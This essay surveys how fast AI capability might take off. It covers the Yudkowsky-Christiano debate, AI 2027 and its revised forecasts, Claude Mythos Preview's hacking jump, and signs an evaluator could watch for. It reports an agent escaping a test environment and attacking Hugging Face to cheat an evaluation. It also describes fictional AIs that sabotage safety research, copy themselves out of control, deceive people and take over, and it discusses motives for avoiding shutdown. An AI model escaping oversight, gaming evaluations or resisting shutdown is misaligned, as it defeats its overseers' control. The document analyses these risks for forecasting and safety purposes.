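Hanson doubts that one insight is ever enough. His example is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing, email and hypertext. But it never became radically more productive, and broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community. Companies have improved language models in much the same way.

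Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. He thinks the leap from chimpanzees to humans is a poor counterexample, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, while developers try to make each AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replies that this may explain why that leap was abrupt, but doesn't rule out a similar leap in AI. He accepts that there will be precursors, but thinks that they may come a month, or even an hour, before the extremely powerful AI, and that the world won't have time to use them.

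The length of that interval is what they really disagree about, and Christiano estimates it from the point where AI contributes as much to research as people do. Suppose people's contribution stays at 1 while AI's rises from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Total research output then goes

$$1.125,\quad 1.25,\quad 1.5,\quad 2,\quad 3,\quad 5,\quad 9.$$

AI's contribution equals people's at the fourth figure, and AI does most of the work soon afterwards, but there is no single moment when it takes over. The sequence takes six years if AI's contribution doubles every year and one year if it doubles every two months, but it is equally smooth in both cases.

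Christiano expected this doubling to take about a year around the crossover, rather than weeks. Once AI had made research twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. If that pattern held, any number of further doublings would fit within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

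Ajeya Cotra applied the continuity argument to language models in 2023, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She argued that each new generation of models would take over more of the work of AI research, so research could become vastly faster before any superintelligence existed. She was objecting to popular accounts of Good's idea, in which progress is predictable while people do all the research and suddenly takes off once a superintelligence does all of it. Cotra noted that researchers were already delegating small jobs to models such as GPT-4, and she knew of one who had put off six hours of coding tasks when ChatGPT went down.

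The evidence so far favours Cotra and Christiano on this point. METR's assessment found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic while people still did the most important parts, so the first phase has ended but the second hasn't begun. This doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

A sudden jump is most likely when AI takes over the last work that people still do. If AI works 100 times as fast as people but leaves them the 10% of the work that takes good judgement, research runs only about 9 times as fast as it did without AI. If AI then acquired that judgement overnight, research would run 100 times as fast.

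Christiano expects that by the time companies remove people from a process, those people will only be improving its output modestly. For example, with the same numbers, an AI that wasted nine-tenths of its effort through poor judgement would still make research 10 times as fast if it never had to wait for anyone. The company could hand research over to the AI at that point, and progress would then speed up gradually as the AI's judgement improved. But if work done with poor judgement produces nothing of value, however much of it there is, people would stay until the AI's judgement was good, and the change when they left could be abrupt.

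### An economic test

Christiano also expressed continuity as an economic forecast that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. Growth has nearly always followed this pattern, with output doubling over a given period only after it had doubled over a period four times as long. According to AI Impacts, the only exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

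The forecast is a poor test, though, of how smoothly the technology develops. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily yet have no major effect on the economy until late. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. If total output starts at 100, it rises to about 101, 110, 200 and then 1,100 in successive years. AI's growth rate never changes, but the economy grows 9% in the second year, 82% in the third and 450% in the fourth. When the first one-year doubling begins, output is only about 12% above its starting level, so Christiano's four-year doubling hasn't happened.

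Yudkowsky expects regulation to hold output back too. If it is illegal to build houses, he says, it will be illegal for AI to build them. World output could therefore stay on trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules. The change would then look sudden in the economic data, even if the technology had developed smoothly.

### Sudden abilities and scoring

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that his theory permitted and some that it ruled out. It permitted an AI that researchers pushed smoothly up to average human ability but that couldn't improve itself, though he said this would count against him to some degree. Language models have followed something close to this path. His theory ruled out an AI that kept improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. That may be happening now in mathematics, but the same models fail at ordinary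 office work, so it isn't a clear test of the theory. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would consist of many specialised systems that could match a human only collectively. That view has held up better, since today's leading models are general.

Some abilities seemed to appear from nowhere as language models grew. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that a lot of things appeared to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Whether they did depends partly on the scoring. Take a sum with a ten-digit answer, and assume that a model's errors on the digits are independent. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer makes steady improvement look like a leap:

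| Chance of getting each digit right | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would think the model had suddenly learned to add, but counting the correct digits would have shown that it was getting close. Scoring can therefore create an apparent jump, which we can check for by giving the same answers partial credit. But sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, since a bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit in ten. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI that hides its actions from its operators. A small gain in its ability to hide them can completely change its behaviour, because an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then it has a reason to act.

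A smooth curve can also be an artefact of how it was calculated. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) finds no inflection point in AI progress between 2012 and 2025. But El Louadi calculated his curve from the growth in training compute, using a standard formula for how compute reduces prediction error, rather than from test results, so it would be smooth whatever the models could do. He also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a popular benchmark, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, but scores can't exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top.

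### The jump in hacking ability

The best recent candidate for a real jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and extrapolated the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend would have reached about seven months later, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

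All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain Mythos Preview's jump. One of the benchmarks on which it jumped gives partial credit for up to 16 steps towards taking control of a browser's code, and another counts the average number of steps completed in a simulated attack on a network. Several older benchmarks hid the jump at first, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on them and so seemed equally good.

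Mythos Preview's jump was in exploiting known software flaws. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding new ones. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

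Part of the seven months may reflect a steepening trend, since GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, by about three months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports a UK government assessment that AI's hacking abilities now double every four months, instead of every eight as before. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

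The case for a jump in general ability is weaker. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* relays an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos breaks the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies. On that reading, Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models and moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis means much.

So the jump was worth months of progress in one part of one field, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires a leap across most fields at once. It still mattered in practice. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact.

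### What insiders see first

Anthropic's staff saw a smaller jump than the public did. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so people inside the company saw an intermediate step. The same difference between what insiders and the public see had confused the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021. Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's programming model Codex had "suddenly popped into existence" at a high level. When Christiano questioned this, Yudkowsky explained that he was comparing it with earlier products, not OpenAI's earlier internal prototypes.

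The gap between internal and public models grows as progress speeds up, even if companies take no longer to release them. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. With a six-month delay, the internal model's lead depends on how quickly ability doubles:

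| Ability doubles every | Internal model's lead over the public one |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

In the last case, infrequent releases would turn the staff's monthly doublings into large leaps for the public.

Companies might also stop releasing their best models. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. By the abstract's broader count, 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. The most common reasons for expecting companies to keep them were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers uses up chips. One participant thought that a company would train a large model, keep it, and sell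 smaller models trained on its outputs. The main argument for public release was that companies that need to raise billions have to show investors growing revenue.

### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, having invited 182. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers found them through papers on the subject, conference workshops and personal recommendations. This made people already interested in self-improving AI much more likely to be in the sample, so the counts below are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified the participants' positions for the charts.

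Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome.

Company researchers disagreed about how sudden the change would be. One said that once models reach a "bootstrapping level", for instance by learning to judge their own answers, human time would stop limiting progress. Another expected something "much more gradual" and criticised the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement isn't happening today and will start one day when somebody gets it working. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having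 the ideas to be harder for AI. This is consistent with judgement being the last ability AI acquires, but it doesn't show whether AI would acquire it gradually.

The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that becomes self-sustaining "past a certain point". Participants who thought an explosion was possible therefore accepted that there was a threshold, but this didn't indicate how quickly they expected AI to cross it. The interviews took place before Mythos and before METR's assessment.

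Some participants thought experience explained the split between companies and universities. A former company researcher said that staff had repeatedly seen two years of progress overturn people's objections. More sceptical participants replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Both explanations are probably partly right, but outsiders can't easily separate them while the evidence stays inside the companies. One forecaster said it would be a sign of a fast takeoff if companies began keeping many very advanced systems for internal use only.

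## What the early stages would look like

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a widely read story of a fast takeoff. It follows OpenBrain, an invented company that keeps its best models to itself, from mid-2025 to October 2027, when the story splits into two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. They and their three co-authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning events would go more slowly about four times out of five.

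### *AI 2027*, stage by stage

Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends trends that already existed when it came out. Agents bungle simple errands in 2025, write much of OpenBrain's code in early 2026, and by late 2026 have thrown the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. From January 2027, AI's own contribution to AI research becomes the main force in the story. Four milestones mark how far it has got, and Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define them roughly as follows:

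- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but 30 times as fast. It is cheap enough that 5% of the company's compute can run 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole research job, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human. Its lead over the best researcher at the company is twice the best researcher's lead over a typical one, measured in doublings. If the best researcher is 4 times as good as a typical one, this system is 16 times as good as the best.
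- A superintelligence has that kind of lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

The story also gives a progress multiplier for each stage, but the multiplier covers only algorithms. The story attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growing compute, which AI does not speed up in the story. When algorithms improve 10 times as fast, overall progress is therefore only about 5 times as fast.

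| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of algorithmic progress | What the public has or knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Agent-1 itself |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times | No change |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 times | No change |
| August to September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 25 to 50 times | Agent-3-mini, a weaker model released in July |
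| October 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 times | A leaked memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company |

In March, algorithmic progress goes only from 3 to 4 times its normal speed, even though OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 top programmers sped up 30-fold. Experiments still take time to run, and people still choose most of them because Agent-3 is weak at "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing.

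By June, Agent-3 has picked up much of that skill. Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful. When researchers suggest an idea, they often get a report that the AI tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The best researchers still contribute, and progress would slow by half without them. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think roughly 50 times as fast as a person, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

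Few people outside the company know any of this. In January, knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities is limited to the team that built it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and a number of Chinese spies. China steals the model in February. The US president sees an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing, but Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't, because OpenBrain promised to share models before "deployment", which it defines as release to customers. When rival companies release their own automated programmers in July, these are only nearly as good as what OpenBrain had in January. Based on the story's figures for how much AI speeds up research, OpenBrain has by then made more than two further years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace.

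Then the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that could expose its real goals. A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to slow down. Lifland summarises both endings in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If the committee votes to keep racing, Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. Companies and governments put the AI in charge of more and more, mainly because it is so capable, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and humans narrowly keep control.

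In the racing ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. To get dates like this, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without AI, then simulated how much faster AI would make it. Getting from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher would take people about four years without AI. With AI speeding up progress between 5 and 25 times, it would take about four months. The next step would take people 19 years without AI, and also about four months with it.

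The last step is much less certain. The central estimate is that it would take 95 years of unaided human work, but the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The resulting median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. The story is therefore a better guide to the order of the stages than to the speed of the later ones.

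### How the forecast has changed

The authors moved their dates later during most of 2025 and have moved them earlier in 2026. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that Kokotajlo founded, predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the model behind the story had. Lifland's own forecast gave full automation a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. The delay came more from better modelling than from new evidence. In particular, the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

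Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is a slightly lower milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software development.

The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November, five days after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a superhuman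 AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They estimate from METR's figures that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's version of their model three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. METR's finding contradicted the assumption behind their move to later dates in December, so a big revision made sense. But the forecast has moved by years and back again within twelve months, so the latest date should have wide error bars too.

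Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One extrapolates how much of its research Anthropic has automated, and another extrapolates the speed-ups that staff report. These aren't really independent, since much of the data comes from a single company. The self-reported speed-ups may also be too high.

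#### How 2026 compared with the story

Until November, AI progress had been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90% in August. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

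The averages combine good and bad predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. As predicted, agents became good at coding well before they could do the rest of AI research. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, close to the predicted six, but the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI companies into a single project as it does in the story. In February, the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas in the story OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it.

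OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 secret and unreleased for months because nobody else has anything as good. A company with a rival two months behind would risk losing its customers if it did the same.

On the new estimate, AI's speed-up of progress is about five months ahead of the story's schedule. This doesn't contradict the earlier grades, which averaged many measures, though the speed-up of research had been one of the measures furthest behind. The size of the lead depends on how one converts between the multipliers for overall progress and algorithmic progress. With the story's half-and-half split, overall progress at 1.7 times its normal speed means algorithms improving 2.4 times as fast, and OpenBrain passes that level around January 2027. This rough method gives a lead of two or three months.

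Forecasters who thought the story moved too fast have had to reconsider. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the models behind the story before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, it found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in the debate with Yudkowsky, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

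In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are changing their minds too quickly. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but now raises two objections. First, METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which doesn't show how quickly an automated researcher would become superhuman at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think this later stage will be slow, for example because data from other fields is hard to collect. Second, Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more compute for experiments.

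The first objection is stronger. It doesn't undermine the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but it removes much of the support for the 35 to 65%. If the second objection is also right, AI's contribution is below 1.7 and both forecasts are too early.

### Two other stories

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a story in which the decisive change happens in a single night. A company called Galvanic has built a model, Sable, that reasons in strings of numbers instead of English and performs better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it overnight on some 200,000 chips to work on famous unsolved mathematics problems, and by morning Sable has a plan of its own. It puts off building a more intelligent successor because, like its makers, it can't be sure that what it builds would share its goals. It gathers resources first and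 becomes superintelligent only near the end of the story, after a pandemic has made people dependent on its medical research.

The trigger is the weakest part because it requires a jump across many abilities at once, and there is little evidence so far for jumps of that kind. Even Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis came after an earlier failure and with a mathematician's guidance.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is closer to *AI 2027*. In this scenario, a company called OpenEye sells an agent that can use a computer. Inside the company, a much stronger successor, U3, improves through repeated rounds of automated practice and then takes over the research. OpenEye's staff understand less and less of what it does. U3 eventually provokes a war between the United States and China and uses it as cover for its own attack.

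In both stories the system gets copies of itself out of its developer's control before anyone realises what it wants.

| | *AI 2027* (racing ending) | Sable | Clymer's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the gain | AI takes over one company's AI research | One night of reasoning on a huge number of chips | Automated practice, then automated research |
| How long it takes | Nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | One night for the first jump, much longer for superintelligence | About two years from the first computer-using agent to the takeover |
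| First outward move | Winning trust as an adviser to executives and officials | Gathering money, computers and human helpers | Setting up outside the company, then provoking a war |
| What outsiders notice | Weaker models on sale, then a leaked memo | A successful product, then a pandemic | Useful products, then a war |

All three systems persuade or deceive people at some point, though they also rely on other abilities. In all three stories, the public learns very little until late. That is weak evidence about what would happen in reality, because a writer depicting a successful takeover has to make the warnings easy to miss or ignore.

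### Signs, and who could see them

Most of the early signs in these stories would also appear if AI were improving quickly without a self-sustaining feedback loop.

| Who could see it | Sign | Would ordinary fast progress also produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | AI completes more of the research unaided | Yes, until research continues at full speed without people |
| Company staff | Researchers can no longer follow the work | Partly, since no one follows everything in a large project |
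| Evaluators and governments | Research spending shifts from staff to compute | Yes |
| Evaluators and governments | Researchers spend their time reviewing AI's work instead of doing their own | Yes |
| Evaluators and governments | AI systems undermine their developers' instructions more often | Yes, if people simply use more agents |
| Evaluators and governments | Progress doubles and AI is the likely cause | No, but a doubling could also be as far as it goes |
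| The public | New models come out faster | Yes |
| The public | Discoveries appear that no released model could have made | Yes |
| The public | Companies hold models back | Yes |

#### Inside a company

Staff at AI companies have the best view of the early stages, because they can see how much of the research AI completes with only high-level supervision. That share rose steeply at Anthropic this year, but the work AI has taken over might be the easy part. The definition of the automated coder gives a sharper test. Coding is essentially automated if managers would rather lose all their programmers than their AI. Lifland and colleagues define the superhuman researcher similarly, by asking whether a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI.

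The other sign visible inside a company is that people can no longer judge the AI's work. In *AI 2027*, by April 2027 people need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. A company could measure this as hours of checking per hour of AI work. Staff at any large software company rely on code they have never read, so a high ratio alone is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if senior researchers could no longer tell whether a result in their own speciality was right without asking another AI.

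#### Evaluators and governments

People outside the company need numbers that the company can report or an inspector can check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper, proposes several. One is the capital share of research spending, which is the fraction spent on compute and other equipment rather than salaries. Another is how researchers divide their time. The paper also proposes counting subversion incidents, in which an AI system works against its developers' instructions or oversight, and checking whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

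None of these measures alone would identify an intelligence explosion. A company that doubles its data centres and hires nobody raises its capital share even if its agents do no research. Incidents should be counted per million agent tasks or something similar, because twice as many agents will produce about twice as many incidents even if their behaviour stays the same. The measures are more useful together. If progress sped up while compute for experiments grew as usual and researchers moved from doing the work to reviewing it, AI labour would be the most likely explanation.

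Anthropic's warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" combines two of these conditions. As Cotra describes the policy in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to automated research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. This second condition excludes most ordinary causes of fast progress, so the threshold is a better sign than any of the public ones.

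Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is disputed. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. If the policy counts the whole doubling that METR found as long as AI is plausibly the main cause, Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If it counts only AI's own contribution, the figure is about 1.7, which is too low. Cotra's summary of the policy fits the first reading better. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met the threshold, largely using data that nobody else can see.

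OpenBrain would cross the same threshold in January 2027, when a threefold speed-up in algorithms doubles overall progress. In the racing ending, superintelligence follows eleven months later. If the story is roughly right, the threshold gives a useful early warning. But progress could double and then level off because discoveries become harder. A second measurement several months later would help distinguish these cases, especially if AI's contribution had kept rising while compute grew at its usual rate.

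Governments may also need agreements that cover the models a company uses internally. In the story, British officials don't find out about Agent-3 because their agreement covers only models that the company is about to release.

#### The public

Faster releases are the easiest sign to observe and probably the least informative. The AI Futures Project notes that releases became more frequent in 2025, and thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably further-trained versions of one base model. Competition alone would be enough to explain the faster pace. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases no new model for about half a year while its research speeds up the most, so a long gap between releases from a leading company could be more worrying than frequent releases.

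An unexplained discovery, such as a proof or a drug candidate beyond the reach of any public model, would show that a company has something better in private, but not how the company got it. Private models are normally a few months ahead of public ones because testing takes time, and one brilliant result may come from applying a great deal of compute and expert help to one problem.

Companies also hold models back for ordinary reasons. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and the organisations that received it could describe what it did. OpenBrain also cites danger when it withholds Agent-2, but it mainly wants to use the model for its own research. The public would hear the same explanation in both cases. The share of its compute that a company uses to run the model internally would be more telling, but finding that out would again require access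 to company data.

### Altman's singularity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an internal evaluation. Elon Musk also said that the singularity had arrived, in reply to a post that mentioned the incident.

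Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He accepted that escaping a test environment would be part of a singularity, but said that AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The agent had been trying to complete a task people gave it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

Jackson is right about the incident, which is a clear case of the kind of subversion that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes to count. But one case doesn't give a rate, and it has little to do with how fast research is moving. Using his standard to test for the singularity would also detect it very late. In *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't deliberately pursue its own goals against the company until September 2027. By then algorithms are improving 50 times as fast as they would without AI, and anyone waiting for Jackson's sign would have missed most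 of the intelligence explosion.

Altman's standard for the singularity has the opposite fault, because almost any advance would meet it. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" describes a gradual change in which remarkable new abilities soon become routine. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against a singularity defined that way. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, meant something much more drastic. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045.

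Better evidence supported a more modest claim, that AI had begun to speed up AI research substantially. The share of Anthropic's research that was automated was rising steeply that summer, and METR later found that progress at Anthropic had been faster since the previous autumn. But in July the public had seen none of this. Altman may have seen similar figures at OpenAI, but he didn't present any, and the Hugging Face incident couldn't replace them as evidence.

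The usual futurist meaning, a period when AI advances faster than people can foresee, is easier to test because people write forecasts down. In August, a few weeks after Altman spoke, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the pace it had predicted in April 2025. People had foreseen the general course of events more than a year ahead and had expected it to go faster, which counts against Altman. The November estimate counts slightly in his favour, because only three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's model. But one surprise could just mean that the model was wrong. Altman's claim would be much harder to dismiss if careful forecasts kept missing in the same direction by growing margins.

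## Why a system might turn to persuasion first

The AI in the racing ending of *AI 2027* gains much of its power as a trusted adviser, and the prisoner in Vinge's essay gets free by giving advice. Both stories assume that the system seeks influence, meaning that it reliably chooses actions that give it more say over people and computers, even when nobody asked for that. It needn't have feelings to do this. Without such an aim, a superhumanly persuasive model is a tool, and the danger depends mostly on who uses it.

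### Whether it would want influence

The standard argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, includes the two theses that explain why a system might want influence over people. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals, so we can't count on a very intelligent system to be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims serve almost any final goal. A system that aims to prove as many theorems as possible will prove more with more chips, and none after people switch it off. A system that aims to make profits or cure patients would also have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and influence over people would help with both.

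How strong that reason is depends on the goal and on the risk of getting caught. To take invented numbers, suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing a task with the chips its developer provides, and a 99% chance if it secretly obtains more. If $p$ is the chance that people catch it and shut it down first, the extra chips are worth taking only if

$$0.99 \times (1-p) > 0.90,$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 9%. But if the goal is so ambitious that extra chips raise the chance of success from 10% to 60%, taking them pays even when $p$ is as high as 83%. Open-ended, ambitious goals therefore create a much stronger motive than ordinary jobs do. In either case, a method that people rarely detect is worth more to the system.

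But a well-trained system may have no such aim. The convergence thesis describes what would be useful across a wide range of possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random from that range. They reward models for finishing limited tasks and for stopping when told to. A model could learn to treat permission as part of the task, aiming, for example, to prove theorems using only the chips it has been given. Chips it took without permission wouldn't help it achieve that aim. Whether training reliably produces systems like this is an empirical question that can't be settled from the two theses.

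The evidence so far is mixed. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July shows that systems already take unauthorised steps to complete a short task, but it showed no sign of having a lasting goal. A plan to win people over would usually need a goal that lasts for weeks or months, across many conversations.

People could also supply the motive. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when prompted to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS, produced empathic and coercive arguments for doing so. Being willing to persuade on request is different from wanting influence, but a person who wants influence could use that willingness. A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, considers a case in which a foreign state tampers with a model's training data to give it a secret loyalty.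 The model would then seek influence on the state's behalf, whatever its developer intended.

### Influence without a plan

A system can change people's beliefs without aiming to, so *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, without the usual requirement of intent. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom the company asked in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Over many conversations, Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended this. He went public after Google put him on leave.

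Commercial companion chatbots come closer to deliberate influence. The makers of Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that many people treat as a romantic partner, designed it to keep conversations going. By their own count, its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine when people text one another. Emotional attachment helps produce long conversations, and it also makes users easier to persuade.

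Sam Altman described a larger version of this in October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said most people who think about AI safety worry about either bad people using AI or an AI that deliberately takes over. He finds a third possibility scarier, in which models "accidentally take over the world". If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from the conversations, the model might subtly convince people of something without intending to.

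Training that rewards pleasing people doesn't lead directly to that outcome. A model that flatters a billion users tells each of them more or less what they already think. This makes people on both the left and the right surer of their existing views, so the effects partly cancel out across the population. The effects would not cancel out if the model nudged all billion users in the same direction on some question, and if 1% of them changed their minds, that would be 10 million people.

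Models can influence people this way without a motive, and on a small scale they already do. In that limited sense persuasion does come first, but it isn't strategic. A model with an accidental bias wouldn't look for the people who control its hardware or hide the bias from them.

### How persuasion moved up the list

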